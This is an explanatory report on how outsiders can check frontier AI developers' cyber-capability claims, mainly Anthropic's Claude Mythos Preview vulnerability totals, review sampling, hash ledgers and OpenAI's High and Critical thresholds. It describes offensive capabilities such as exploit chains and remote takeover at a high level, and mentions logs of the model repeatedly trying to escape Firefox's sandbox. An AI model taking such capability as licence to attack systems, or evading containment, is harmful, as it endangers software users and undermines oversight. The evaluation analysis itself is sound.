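# Independent validation of frontier AI models' cyber capability claims

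## What is claimed and who can check it

Independent validation of an AI model's cyber capabilities means that outsiders check the developer's claims about what the model can do in computer security. A dispute in April 2026 showed how hard that can be. Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, had just announced Claude Mythos Preview and given access only to selected companies and open-source developers. *Assessing Claude Mythos Preview's cybersecurity capabilities* (Carlini, Cheng and colleagues, 2026), written on Anthropic's behalf, reported that the model had found thousands of software vulnerabilities of high or critical severity. Jon Martindale replied the same week in Tom's Hardware (*Anthropic's Claude Mythos isn't a sentient super-hacker, it's a sales pitch*) that the claim rested on 198 reports that people had reviewed.

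The dispute was over how much a small reviewed sample can support, not over the figure of 198, which came from Anthropic's post. Hardly anyone outside Anthropic could settle it, because maintainers, the people responsible for each piece of software, had fully patched fewer than 1% of the flaws, and Anthropic was withholding details of the rest to avoid helping attackers.

### From vulnerability to attack

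A vulnerability is a software flaw that an attacker could use to do something the owner does not allow. To take advantage of it, the attacker needs an exploit, which is working code or a set of steps that uses the flaw to achieve a goal, such as running commands on someone else's computer. An attack uses one or more exploits against a real target, where the attacker may also have to move between machines and avoid detection.

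A total count of vulnerabilities does not distinguish flaws that give an attacker control of a machine from the many that do not. Carlini and colleagues describe a 16-year-old flaw in FFmpeg, a widely used video library, that they judged less than critical and hard to exploit. In OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security, Mythos Preview found a 27-year-old flaw that lets an outsider crash a machine over the network. It also found flaws in the Linux kernel, the core of that operating system, that an attacker could trigger remotely, but several thousand scans yielded no working remote exploit because Linux has further layers of defence. The model did better from inside a Linux machine, where in nearly a dozen cases it chained several flaws into a working exploit of the kind that can give an ordinary user full control. In FreeBSD, another operating system, it found a flaw and wrote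 an exploit that gives anyone on the internet complete control of a server running a particular file-sharing service.

A severity rating, usually on a scale from low to critical, is meant to express how much damage an attacker could do with a flaw. It is a judgement, and competent people can disagree about it. The Mythos Preview model proposed ratings, and security contractors hired by Anthropic reviewed them.

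The FreeBSD flaw has an entry, CVE-2026-4747, in the public catalogue of known vulnerabilities. Outsiders can look up this CVE record, but it does not show that anyone can exploit the flaw. Carlini and colleagues gave the model a list of 100 known Linux kernel flaws from 2024 and 2025. The model picked out 40 as possibly exploitable, and more than half of its attempts on those 40 succeeded, so at least 21 of the 100 flaws led to working exploits.

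Those Linux flaws were N-days, vulnerabilities that maintainers had already disclosed and patched but that remain dangerous on any machine without the fix. A zero-day is a vulnerability unknown to the maintainers, so no patch exists. The difference matters to testers because a model may have memorised an N-day from its training data. Carlini and colleagues argue that a model cannot have memorised a flaw nobody knew about.

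Testers mostly use substitutes for real attacks. One is the capture-the-flag task, a self-contained hacking puzzle that the model passes if it retrieves a string hidden behind a security weakness. Scoring is simple, but each puzzle covers only a small part of what an attacker does, and many of the puzzle sets have become too easy for current models. According to Axios' *New OpenAI models likely pose "high" cybersecurity risk, company says* (2025), OpenAI's GPT-5 scored 27% on one such exercise in August 2025, and its GPT-5.1-Codex-Max scored 76% in November. By September 2026 OpenAI had retired its internal set as saturated, meaning that scores were too close to the maximum to distinguish one model from the next.

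A cyber range is a simulated computer network in which a model must carry out a multi-step attack, using what it gains at each step to take the next. Ranges test whether a model can sustain a long, coherent operation, and the result depends heavily on elicitation, meaning the prompts, tools, computing budget and settings that testers use to draw out the model's best performance. *A shared playbook for trustworthy third party evaluations* (OpenAI, 2026) reports that GPT-5.5 did better on OpenAI's ranges when the surrounding software condensed earlier work so that the model could keep track of it.

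### Five kinds of claim

Developers make five kinds of claims about a model's cyber capability: that it found a certain number of flaws, achieved a certain benchmark score, completed an attack without human help, reached a capability threshold, or did not reach one. Evidence that settles one kind of claim can be nearly useless for another.

A claimed total of flaws, such as Anthropic's "thousands", is accurate if the findings are real, distinct and as severe as the company says. A model's report is only a candidate finding until a person has checked it, and a large total may consist mostly of candidates. To check the total, an outsider would need the reports or a fairly drawn sample of them. In April 2026 Anthropic instead published cryptographic hashes, which work as fingerprints of documents, for some of its unreleased reports and exploits. It promised to release each document within 135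 days of reporting the flaw. Once a document is released, anyone can use its hash to confirm that Anthropic already had it in April. Outsiders can then check the findings that have hashes, but they cannot confirm the total from those alone.

A benchmark score is a model's result on a fixed set of tasks under stated conditions. ExploitBench contains 41 known flaws in V8, the JavaScript engine of the Chrome browser, and OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports a score of 100% for Astra. (A system card is the document in which a developer reports a model's tests, risks and safeguards, usually at release.) In principle, a benchmark score is the easiest claim to check, since anyone with the tasks and the same access to the model can rerun the test. But that access may be restricted. OpenAI notes in *Path to Astra* (2026) that the results there reflect Daybreak Blue, a restricted programme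 for defensive security work, so an ordinary customer could not count on reproducing them.

Validation also involves judging what a test score shows about a model's real-world capability. In its playbook, OpenAI asks evaluators to state which claim a test is meant to support. Testing every model under identical conditions allows a fair comparison, but it may understate what any one model could do with tools better suited to it.

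A claim that a model completed an attack without human help concerns a single event, so one good demonstration is enough to prove it. Running the exploit on a fresh copy of the target easily shows whether it gives control. Verifying that no human helped is harder, because an outsider needs the full log of the run. Carlini and colleagues define "fully autonomously" as no human involvement after the initial request, and say the FreeBSD exploit met that standard. They add that an independent security company had got an earlier Claude model to exploit the same flaw, but only with human guidance. In their own browser work, Mythos Preview built the first stage alone, and staff then worked with it to turn one such exploit into a web page that lets an attacker write to the visitor's operating system kernel. A reader who saw only the finished page could not tell which parts were the model's.

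A capability threshold is a level of dangerous ability, defined in a developer's own safety policy, that triggers stronger safeguards. When a developer announces that a model has reached a threshold, it is judging that the evidence meets the written definition. An outsider may accept the evidence and still dispute how the developer interpreted the definition.

A claim that a model has not reached a threshold covers everything the model could do, including under conditions nobody tried, so no finite set of tests can prove it. In the Astra system card, OpenAI calls its evaluations a lower bound and says that different prompts, longer runs or further training might bring out more. OpenAI has still made such claims. In *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026), it says that it had assessed earlier models, including GPT-5.6 Sol, at its "High" cyber level and not at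 "Critical". The same post, published on 7 August, makes a weaker statement about Astra, then unreleased, which is that OpenAI could not rule out that it was Critical. The evidence had not settled the question by then, and OpenAI announced its finding that Astra was Critical on 1 September.

A developer can benefit from reporting either that its model is dangerous or that it is not. Martindale read Anthropic's warnings as partly marketing, and that reading has some merit, since a dangerous model is also an impressive one. But reaching a capability threshold brings costs and delay, so a developer also has a motive to find that its model falls short.

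### OpenAI's "High" and "Critical" levels

Version 2 of OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) classes a model's cyber capability as Critical if the model meets either of two conditions. The first is that the model, equipped with tools, can find zero-days and write working exploits "of all severity levels" for "many hardened real-world critical systems", and can do so "without human intervention". The second is that it can "devise and execute end-to-end novel strategies for cyberattacks" against hardened targets when given "only a high level desired goal". Whether a model qualifies can depend on a single adjective, such as "hardened", which here means fitted with extra defences.

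A model needs to meet only one of the conditions, so it can qualify by writing exploits in a laboratory even if it has never broken into a network, simulated or real. It could also qualify by running novel attacks from start to finish without a broad supply of zero-days.

A model reaches the High level if it removes existing bottlenecks to scaling up cyber operations, for example by automating whole operations against "reasonably hardened targets" or the discovery and exploitation of "operationally relevant vulnerabilities". OpenAI's general definitions describe High as a significant increase in existing risks of severe harm, and Critical as a new kind of threat without ready precedent. A model that lets criminals run familiar attacks in far greater numbers is therefore High. To be Critical, a model must use flaws or strategies that nobody has seen before to defeat well-defended systems.

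For a High model, OpenAI requires safeguards against misuse before outside release, and safeguards against the model's own misbehaviour before large-scale internal use. For a Critical model, it requires safeguards during development, whether or not it plans a release. Under the framework's table of thresholds, OpenAI must also halt further development until it has specified what safeguards would be adequate.

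None of these definitions includes numbers. They don't specify how many systems count as "many", or which defences turn a "reasonably hardened" target into a "hardened" one, so two competent experts could watch the same exploit run and place the model at different levels. OpenAI resolves such doubts internally. Its Safety Advisory Group makes recommendations, its leadership accepts or rejects them, and a committee of its board oversees the process. The wording may also change. Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) reported in August that the company was rewriting the framework as its models approached or reached the Critical levels, although OpenAI still applied the existing cyber conditions to Astra in September.

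### Who can check, and how independent they are

The developer sees the most evidence and has the most at stake. It may hire a security firm, as Anthropic did to validate vulnerability reports before sending them on, but the firm sees only what the developer gives it. Private evaluators, such as the security company Irregular and the research organisation METR, test models with their own methods. Government institutes do similar work, chiefly the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) and the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). OpenAI's *Helping build shared standards for advanced AI* describes testing partnerships with both. Software maintainers can confirm or reject reports about their own software without access to the model, but they see only the reports that someone chose to send.

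Auditors examine the company more than the model. They read records and interview staff to judge whether the company's evidence supports its conclusions and whether it followed its own rules. Such audits are common in other industries. Brundage (2026) observes that AI systems receive less rigorous outside scrutiny than consumer products, company accounts or food supply chains.

"Independent" can describe very different arrangements among these groups, depending on who designs the test, who runs it, who pays, who controls access to the model, and who decides on publication.

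Stanford HAI's *Strengthening AI Accountability Through Better Third Party Evaluations* quotes Rumman Chowdhury, head of the evaluation organisation Humane Intelligence, on the usual practice: "companies write their own tests and they grade themselves". This can still happen when outsiders are involved. OpenAI's *Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing* (2025) distinguishes evaluations in which outside teams apply their own methods from reviews in which outsiders comment on OpenAI's methods. OpenAI chose a review when it wanted to know how dangerous its open-weight model gpt-oss could become if a malicious user retrained it, reasoning that few outside groups had the infrastructure to repeat the experiment. The reviewers' advice changed the procedure, but OpenAI designed and ran the test, so the result deserves less weight than one from a test that outsiders ran themselves.

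OpenAI offers to pay all its outside assessors, though some decline, and says that payment never depends on the result. METR's *How we recommend assessing risks of loss of control* states that METR takes no compensation for its risk assessments, though companies have given it model access and free usage. AI Evaluator Forum's *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026), an open letter from more than 100 researchers and heads of organisations, sets a stricter standard for evaluators who work inside AI companies. It would rule out payment that depends on findings, ownership by a frontier AI company, and any other significant commercial business with one. The last condition seems the most demanding, because a firm that sells security services to a developer has a reason to stay on good terms with it even when the fee for the test is fixed.

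Before a model is released, its developer decides who can test it. METR has evaluated some models, including DeepSeek-R1, after release without their makers' involvement, but this is not possible when a developer restricts a model to chosen partners. Refusals and filters in the public product can hide what a model is able to do, so capability testers want a version with safeguards disabled. OpenAI says it has given cybersecurity testers models both with and without safeguards. However, GovAI's *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* notes that outside evaluators have mostly done pre-deployment testing through external interfaces, and argues for employee-like access to internal systems, staff and documents. In November 2026 OpenAI began a pilot of this kind with four organisations. According to OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, the pilot covers alignment, safeguards and monitoring,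 so it does not directly test claims about hacking skill.

Outside testers concede the most on publication. OpenAI reviews and approves what its assessors publish, for confidentiality and factual accuracy, and the contract excerpts it has released treat the outputs of unreleased models as confidential. For METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, the participating companies similarly approved which non-public information METR could disclose. Some of these restrictions have good reasons, especially when a report describes an unpatched flaw. The signatories of the AI Evaluator Forum letter accept redaction on such grounds but want it to be limited in time and want evaluators to keep editorial control. Without those conditions, a reader of a favourable outside report cannot tell whether the evaluator found nothing worse or was not free to say so. Apollo Research, one of the four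 organisations in OpenAI's pilot, negotiated a partial remedy. According to its *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026), OpenAI has agreed to let it publicly explain the conditions and limits of its work.

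## Vulnerability totals and the share reviewed by people

Anthropic's figure of "thousands" came from an automated search. Carlini and colleagues placed each program and its source code in an isolated container and gave Mythos Preview a one-paragraph prompt asking it to find a vulnerability. The model first scored every file from 1 to 5 for how likely it was to contain an interesting bug. Separate copies of the model then examined different files, starting with the highest scores. Each copy read the code, ran the program to test suspected bugs, and either found nothing or produced a bug report with instructions for reproducing the bug and a proof of concept (an input or small program that triggers it). A final copy read each report and rejected bugs it judged to be false or trivial.

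Memory-safety errors, in which a program reads or writes memory it should not touch, can also be checked automatically. A testing tool called AddressSanitizer halts the program when such an error occurs, so a nonexistent bug does not trigger it. According to Carlini and colleagues, all 112 bugs that an earlier Claude model reported in the Firefox browser were real. Logic errors, such as a way around a login page, do not trigger such a tool, and the researchers concede that they could not validate those nearly as well.

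AddressSanitizer can confirm that a bug exists, but people still have to judge how much damage an attacker could do with it. Anthropic sorted its findings and sent the most severe to outside contractors, who had reviewed 198 reports by 7 April. The contractors gave the same severity rating as the model in 89% of these reports and came within one level of it in 98%. Carlini and colleagues extrapolated that if the rest followed the same pattern, Anthropic would have over a thousand more critical vulnerabilities and thousands more of high severity.

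Both percentages measure agreement about severity, so neither is a true positive rate. Agreement can also be high even if the model is poor at recognising critical vulnerabilities. If nearly every report in a batch deserves a "high" rating and the model rates nearly all of them "high", most of its ratings will match the reviewers' ratings.

### Checking the criticism

Tom's Hardware was right that the severity claim was an extrapolation from 198 reviews. Its other main figures came from a separate experiment and were partly wrong. It reported that Mythos Preview had tested over 7,000 open-source "software stacks" and found around 600 "crashable exploits" and 10 severe vulnerabilities. In the experiment Anthropic's post described, the model made one attempt at each of roughly 7,000 entry points (places where a program accepts outside input) in about 1,000 repositories. Carlini and colleagues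 graded the worst crash on a five-tier scale. Mythos Preview caused 595 crashes in the two lowest tiers, a handful in the next two, and ten in the highest, where the attacker gains complete control over what the program does next. Two earlier Claude models each caused about 250 to 275 crashes in the two lowest tiers and one in the third.

Most of the 600 were therefore plain crashes rather than exploits, and the ten were more serious than the word "severe" suggests. The experiment was a benchmark with one attempt per target, so its modest total does not contradict a claim of thousands of vulnerabilities from a longer search over many projects.

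The criticism that outsiders could not check the claim is harder to answer. Carlini and colleagues acknowledged that withholding the details of unpatched flaws made some of their claims hard to verify. In June, the security technologist Bruce Schneier (2026) accepted in *Anthropic's Project Glasswing Update* that the model was finding many vulnerabilities, some of them dangerous, but called it "a big problem" that Anthropic withheld the details and in effect said "trust us". Without describing any unpatched flaw, Anthropic could have explained how it chose the 198 reports and how the ratings differed across severity levels.

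### What 198 reviews can support

The standard error of a proportion *p* in a random sample of size *n* is √(*p*(1 − *p*)/*n*). If Anthropic had drawn the 198 reports at random from everything the model found, the standard error of the 89% figure would be √(0.89 × 0.11/198), or about 2.2 percentage points. Going 1.96 standard errors in each direction would give a 95% interval of roughly 85% to 93%. The Wilson method, which is more accurate for proportions close to 0 or 1, would give about 84% to 93%. If one drew many such samples, about 95% of the intervals calculated this way would contain the true value.

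A random sample of 198 findings gives almost the same interval whether the model has produced 5,000 findings or 5 million, so the small number of reviews is not a strong objection by itself.

Selection is a much bigger problem. Anthropic sent contractors the findings it considered most severe, so the interval applies at best to findings of that kind, and only if Anthropic chose at random among them. Extrapolating to all findings could be far off. Suppose a model produces 5,000 findings, and reviewers agree on 89% of the 1,000 most severe and 50% of the rest. The true agreement rate is then about 58%, but a sample of 198 from the top 1,000 would still give an interval of 84% to 93%. A larger sample from the same group would narrow the interval without correcting the error.

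The formula also assumes that the reports are independent. Several reports about one project may share a coding pattern or a disputed assumption about what attackers can reach, so that all of them are right or wrong together. If the 198 reports came from a few projects, the true uncertainty was greater than the formula gives.

### The May 2026 update

Six weeks later, Anthropic had far more reviews and a larger total. Its *Project Glasswing* (2026), an update on the programme that gives selected organisations access to the model, reported more than 10,000 vulnerabilities of high or critical severity. About 50 partner organisations had found them, largely in their own software. Outsiders could check very little of that total. The partner Cloudflare, an internet infrastructure company, accounted for 400 of the vulnerabilities, and Anthropic published no full breakdown by partner.

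Anthropic's own scan of more than 1,000 open-source projects was a separate count, with 23,019 candidate findings. Press reports combined the two counts. The Next Web's *Anthropic’s Claude Mythos found 10,000 critical vulnerabilities in one month* placed the 10,000 in 1,000 open-source projects and added that only 97 had patches. Those 97 patches were for findings from the open-source scan, for which Anthropic had by then sent maintainers 1,596 reports. About 6% of the reported findings had therefore been patched. Dividing 97 by 10,000 gives a misleading 1% because it mixes the two counts.

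The open-source figures test the April extrapolation. Mythos Preview had rated 6,202 of its 23,019 candidates high or critical. Reviewers, nearly all of them from six outside security firms, had assessed 1,752 of these. They judged 1,587 to be real (90.6%) but only 1,094 to be of high or critical severity (62.4%). Nearly a third of the real ones therefore deserved a lower rating than the model had given, a good deal more than 89% exact agreement would suggest. Anthropic used the new rate to project nearly 3,900 high or critical vulnerabilities from the candidates it already had (62.4% of 6,202 is about 3,870).

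The reviewed findings were still far from a random sample. On the first version of its public dashboard, also dated 22 May, Anthropic (2026) counted 1,900 reviewed findings of all severities. If these include the 1,752, the model had rated about 92% of the reviewed findings high or critical, compared with 27% of all candidates.

Stratified sampling deals with this kind of imbalance. One divides the pool into groups, or strata, draws a random sample from each, and weights each result by the size of its group. The May figures are enough for a rough version with two strata:

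| Model's own rating | Candidates | Share of pool | Reviewed | Judged real |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| High or critical | 6,202 | 26.9% | 1,752 | 1,587 (90.6%) |
| Medium or low | 16,817 | 73.1% | 148 | 139 (93.9%) |

The weighted estimate is 0.269 × 90.6% + 0.731 × 93.9%, or about 93%, with a 95% interval of roughly 90% to 96%. Almost all the uncertainty comes from the lower stratum, where 148 reviews represent nearly 17,000 candidates. The result suggests that Anthropic's preference for severe findings did not inflate the share of real bugs. However, the calculation assumes random selection within each stratum, and Anthropic has published nothing showing that it selected candidates that way. A proper design would also separate memory errors from logic errors, because AddressSanitizer has filtered only the memory errors, and would limit how many reports come from any one project.

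### The dashboard of 2 November 2026

By November the total had grown again and now included findings by other Claude models. The dashboard that Anthropic (2026) updated on 2 November lists counts ranging from suspected flaws to patches and public identifiers. The identifiers are CVE records and GitHub Security Advisories, which are notices that projects publish on the code-hosting site GitHub.

| Stage | Count | Share | What the count supports |
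|---|---|---|---|
| Candidates | 37,966 | | Claude models suspected this many flaws |
| Reviewed by outside firms | 6,376 | 16.8% of candidates | A person outside Anthropic examined about one in six |
| Judged valid | 6,009 | 94.2% of reviewed, 15.8% of candidates | A firm working for Anthropic considered the bug real |
| Reported after outside review | 1,862 | 31.0% of valid | Maintainers received a report that a firm had checked |
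| Reported without that review | 3,225 | 63.4% of all reports | Maintainers received a report that may be false |
| All reported ("disclosed") | 5,087 | 13.4% of candidates | Maintainers of 680 projects heard about this many findings |
| Acknowledged | 3,635 | 71.5% of reports | A maintainer replied |
| Patched | 629 | 12.4% of reports, 1.7% of candidates | A maintainer fixed the code |
| Identifiers issued | 733 | | Public catalogues refer to some of the findings |

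Several of these labels are easy to misread. Anthropic's *About this dashboard* (2026) defines candidates as crashes or "vulnerability hypotheses" before any triage, so the dashboard does not support the claim that "Claude found 37,966 vulnerabilities". Alan Coopersmith, an engineer at Oracle, pointed out on a security mailing list that Anthropic uses "disclosed" for findings it has reported privately to maintainers, rather than for publication. His post, *Anthropic's coordinated vulnerability disclosure dashboard* (2026), also copies the main May figures, which gives outsiders a dated record that Anthropic does not control. "Acknowledged" means only that the maintainer responded, so a reply rejecting the report would also count.

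The 733 identifiers consist of 230 CVE records and 503 GitHub advisories, but the number of flaws cannot be worked out from that total. One finding can have both a CVE record and an advisory. A bug in FreeBSD's terminal code has two CVE records, and a single advisory for the remote-desktop program FreeRDP covers three findings. Maintainers also decide whether to issue an advisory, and some fix bugs without one.

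#### What "valid" includes

Anthropic's true positive rate of 94.2% is the share of reviewed findings that the firms judged to be real. It includes bugs that someone had already reported and bugs that maintainers are unlikely to fix, perhaps because an attacker could rarely reach the code or because the project does not regard that kind of attack as its responsibility. Anthropic says it counts them because it learns the maintainer's view only after sending the report. The rate is therefore not the share of findings that were new vulnerabilities needing a fix. Anthropic also warns that the firms can make mistakes and calls the number of patches a more reliable, though delayed, indicator of impact.

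The rate among the 31,590 unreviewed candidates is unknown. The true total could be anywhere from 6,009, if all of them are false, to 37,599, if all are real. Anthropic says it prioritises findings of high and critical severity, so the reviewed findings are not a random sample. Treating them as one would give an interval of about 93.7% to 94.8%, which overstates how precisely the rate is known.

EconoTimes' *Anthropic Dashboard Lists 37,966 Vulnerability Candidates, 6,009 Confirmed Valid* (2026) compares the November figures with those of 26 August, when the firms had reviewed 5,008 findings. Between those dates, the firms reviewed about 20 findings a day. At that pace, reviewing the remaining candidates would take more than four years, but the firms could review a random sample of 400 in three weeks, enough to estimate the share of real bugs to within five percentage points.

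By August, the number of reviewed findings had risen by 1,368, from 5,008 to 6,376, while the number judged valid had risen by 1,433, from 4,576 to 6,009. Because the valid total rose by more than the reviewed total, Anthropic must have revised some earlier verdicts or stopped counting some findings that the firms had rejected. Its notes on changes between updates mention neither. At least part of the rise in the share judged valid, from 91.4% to 94.2%, therefore comes from changes to how earlier findings were recorded rather than from an improvement in the model's accuracy.

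Patrick Garrity, a researcher at the security company VulnCheck who has followed the programme since April, is suspicious of the rise for a different reason. In VulnCheck's *After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (2026), he finds it odd that the rate went up while Anthropic was marking 1,654 findings as duplicates and withdrawing 419. The definition partly explains this, because a duplicate is still a real bug and so does not lower the rate.

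Duplicates distort the totals more. Anthropic says three of its totals fell between October and November because it found that many reported findings duplicated its other findings and stopped counting them. According to EconoTimes, Anthropic said on 8 October that maintainers had received nearly 5,000 unverified reports. The November figure for reports without outside review is 3,225. If duplicates account for most of that difference, about a third of the unverified reports repeated something else Anthropic had found. The 37,966 candidates are supposed to be distinct, but no person has reviewed most of them, so they probably include more duplicates.

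#### How severe the findings are

The dashboard also compares the model's severity ratings with the firms' for 1,868 findings. The ratings match exactly in 88.0% of cases and come within one level in 97.9%, almost the same as in April. Agreement was much lower for the 302 findings that Claude rated critical, of which the firms rated 170 (56%) critical. The firms rated 189 of the 1,868 findings critical, far fewer than the "over a thousand" extrapolated in April, although the comparison leaves out most of the findings they have judged valid.

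The comparison covers only reviewed findings in Anthropic's public ledger, which lists findings it has reported or plans to report. By May, reviewers had judged 493 of the model's high or critical findings to be real but less severe. The November comparison includes only 57 findings that reviewers moved from high or critical to medium or low. More than 400 downgraded findings are therefore missing, most likely because Anthropic reports the severe ones first. Leaving out so many of the model's errors makes it look better calibrated than it is, so the 88% figure is weak evidence of how accurately Claude rates severity in general.

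Maintainers gave lower severity ratings still. In September, *The Anthropic Glasswing Receipts Are Starting to Trickle In* (Garrity, 2026) compared ratings for ledger findings that both Claude and the maintainer had rated. Claude rated 91.5% of them high or critical, while maintainers rated 51.3% that way. Maintainers chose which findings to rate, so this is not a random sample either. Garrity also notes that the ledger omits the component scores of the Common Vulnerability Scoring System, the usual method for deriving a rating from factors such as whether an attacker needs an account. Without these scores, outsiders can't tell why two ratings differ.

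#### Reports that nobody outside checked

In April, Carlini and colleagues wrote that contractors were validating every report before Anthropic sent it, and promised to announce any relaxation of that rule in advance. According to the 22 May update, Anthropic had sent 1,129 of the 1,596 reports to date without this check, at the maintainers' request. The November dashboard omits the words "at their request" from that count, and Anthropic describes such requests as one of the cases in which it skips the check.

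Anthropic presents this as a shortage of reviewers. In *Launching an opt-in vulnerability-finding service for open-source software*, published on 8 October 2026, the company described itself as "bottlenecked on our human capacity to validate these findings". The company responded with OSS Scanner, a free service that sends reports to projects as soon as the model produces them. Anthropic's *OSS Scanner* page states that participating projects receive reports that no person has reviewed, and recommends the service to projects that already keep up with verified reports.

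This is a reasonable service for a project with time to spare, but it means that for nearly two-thirds of the 5,087 reports, the maintainer is the first person outside Anthropic to check whether the bug is real. According to VulnCheck, the maintainer of the networking tool curl had rejected 19 of the 25 reports he had assessed by early November. *Anthropic's Glasswing Finds Many Security Flaws Yet Delivers Few Fixes* (Poireault, 2026) mistakenly describes 5,276 findings as "validated as real unique vulnerabilities". That figure is the number of ledger entries left after removing duplicates and withdrawals, and it includes thousands of unchecked reports.

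#### Patches

A patch is better evidence than a reviewer's verdict because a maintainer independent of Anthropic has decided that the code needed changing. It does not show that the flaw was severe or exploitable. A missing patch shows very little in the first few months. Anthropic's count of patches rose from 97 in May to 421 by early September and 629 in November. In May, Anthropic said the number was low because most reports were recent, some maintainers fix bugs without announcing it, and many were so overloaded that several had asked Anthropic to slow down.

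Delay cannot explain all of the missing patches. Anthropic had sent 1,596 reports by 22 May. Even if all 629 patches known in November were for those reports, about 60% of them would still have had no known patch more than five months later. Some of the reports will have been duplicates, and Anthropic has surely missed some patches, so the real unpatched share is probably lower. Anthropic also said in May that high and critical bugs took two weeks to patch on average, but an average over bugs that already have patches leaves out the slow ones.

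VulnCheck counts 217 fixes, far fewer than the 629 Anthropic believes maintainers have made. VulnCheck's figure is the number of ledger entries marked "fixed", which outsiders can look up. It reports only 15 new fixes since September, while Anthropic's dashboard added about 200 patches over the same period. Part of the gap exists because Anthropic generally waits 45 days after a patch before publishing full details. But the dashboard already showed 421 patched findings by 8 September, well over 45 days before 2 November, so publication must have fallen behind.

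Outsiders can also find some fixes without Anthropic's help. Garrity searched CVE records, advisories and Linux kernel changes and traced 442 CVE records to Anthropic, nearly twice the 230 on the dashboard. His search covers everything attributable to the company, so the two lists may differ in scope.

### What the hashes prove

For findings that are still secret, Anthropic publishes cryptographic hashes in the ledger. It began with a few in the April post and by November had 7,349 entries, equal to 19.4% of the candidate total. The procedure has four steps:

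1. Anthropic writes up the finding in a file with a fixed format. The file contains the project, the location of the bug, its description, the steps to reproduce it, the severity ratings so far, and a separate hash of the proof of concept.
2. It runs the file through a public function, SHA-3-512, which produces a string of fixed length, and lists that string with a date. Until Anthropic notifies the maintainer, the public sees nothing else.
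3. After sending the report, it adds the status, the date of discovery and the severity ratings.
4. When the disclosure window closes, it names the project and the type of bug and publishes the file. Anyone can then run the same function on the file and compare the result with the string in the ledger.

Changing one character of the file would produce a different string, and nobody knows a practical way to write a second file that produces the same string. A match therefore proves that the file existed in exactly this form when the string was first published. Anthropic cannot wait for someone else to report a bug and then claim to have already known about it, or quietly lower a severity rating later. The string is almost useless to an attacker, who would have to guess the entire file word for word to confirm a suspicion about its contents.

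The proof depends on when an outsider first saw the string. Anthropic takes the "date committed" in the ledger from its own records and warns that this date can be earlier than when it computed or listed the hash. The company has also updated the ledger in large, infrequent batches, and Garrity found that the dates given for revealing details did not match the days the details appeared. An independent copy shows that any string it contains existed by the date the copy was made. Coopersmith's message shows that about 1,600 entries existed on 23 May but does not reproduce them, so dating a particular entry would require a saved copy of the ledger.

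A hash also doesn't show that the report in the file is correct, or that a model found the bug without human help. Two hashed reports can describe the same bug, as the 1,654 duplicates show. Even when a bug is real, the maintainer may already have known about it. In September, Garrity counted 18 published findings that already had a patch before Anthropic reported them.

A company could also list thousands of hashes, reveal the successes and remove the failures. Anthropic guards against this by never removing a hash, so the 419 withdrawn entries remain visible. But if it withdraws an entry before revealing it, the public sees only the hash and the date. Anthropic might have withdrawn the entry because the bug was false, because someone else already knew about it, or because an edit to the file produced a new hash. Outsiders therefore cannot tell from these entries how often the model was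 wrong.

This depends on Anthropic publishing the files, and it has been late. In June, Garrity's *Observations on Anthropic's Vulnerability Disclosure Ledger* found ten entries past the 90-day deadline with no details, and another 168 due within a month. On 16 November, Anthropic acknowledged in *Updating our coordinated vulnerability disclosure policy timelines* (2026) that some high and critical findings were overdue. It gave the maintainers another 30 days, after which it will publish the reports.

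For findings reported from January 2027, Anthropic will shorten the disclosure window from 90 days to 30 for high and critical severity and to 45 for the rest. It argues that other models are increasingly likely to find the same bugs, so the bugs no longer stay secret for three months. Outsiders will be able to check those findings sooner, but the new deadlines do not apply to findings that no person has reviewed, such as those from OSS Scanner.

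## Evidence from maintainers, outside researchers and real incidents

Maintainers can check a model's reports without waiting for Anthropic to publish its files, because they have the code and know what it should do. They also have little reason to overstate the model's ability, since every report makes work for them whether it is right or wrong. Several maintainers have described the reports they received.

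### Firefox

Mozilla, which makes the Firefox browser, fixed 22 security bugs in version 148 after a scan with an earlier Anthropic model, Claude Opus 4.6. It then used an early version of Mythos Preview and fixed another 271 in Firefox 150, released in April 2026. Schneier (2026), in *Claude Mythos Has Found 271 Zero-Days in Firefox*, called this "an extraordinary number".

Mozilla rated 180 of the 271 bugs high severity, 80 moderate and 11 low. SecurityWeek had reasonably but mistakenly inferred that many were probably minor, because the official advisory credited Claude with only three CVE records. According to Mozilla's *Behind the Scenes Hardening Firefox with Claude Mythos Preview*, the company groups bugs found by its own staff under shared CVE records, and three such records in Firefox 150 cover 316 bugs. The three records credited to Claude were for bugs that Anthropic's researchers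 had sent in earlier, which are not part of the 271.

Mozilla rates a bug "high" if normal behaviour, such as visiting a web page, can trigger it. Staff assign the rating from crash symptoms, such as an AddressSanitizer error, and assume that an attacker could exploit the bug with enough effort, generally without building an exploit to check. Firefox also runs web content in a sandbox, a restricted process with little access to the rest of the computer, so an attacker would usually need to combine several bugs. Some of the 271 bugs let an attacker escape the sandbox, but the tests for those assume that the attacker already controls the process inside it. Mozilla's figures are therefore good evidence of serious flaws but provide little evidence about complete attacks.

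These results are also a poor measure of how far Mythos Preview surpasses Opus 4.6, because Mozilla credits them both to better models and to its improved harness, the software that directs a model, gives it tools and runs its tests. Engineers built the harness after the first batch of bugs arrived in February. They watched its early runs, adjusted the prompts and then spread the work over many machines. People still helped choose which parts of the code to scan, and more than 100 contributed code to the fixes.

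Mozilla shipped 423 security fixes in April, compared with 20 to 30 in a typical month of 2025. Outsiders reported 41 of the bugs. Apart from the 271 credited to Mythos Preview, Mozilla's staff found 111, roughly a third of them with Mythos Preview, a third with other models and a third with older techniques such as fuzzing, which feeds a program large amounts of malformed input. Mythos Preview therefore accounts for about 300 of April's fixes and other models for fewer than 40. The gap suggests that Mythos Preview may be better at finding bugs, but earlier releases had already fixed the bugs that other models found first. Mozilla also doesn't say how long it ran each model or how many suspected bugs its staff rejected.

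Outsiders can read some of the evidence because Mozilla made twelve of the bug reports public early, though it calls its selection "somewhat arbitrary". Mozilla also mentions a failure, which is rare in such accounts. Its logs show the model repeatedly trying to escape the sandbox by a route that an earlier redesign had closed.

### curl

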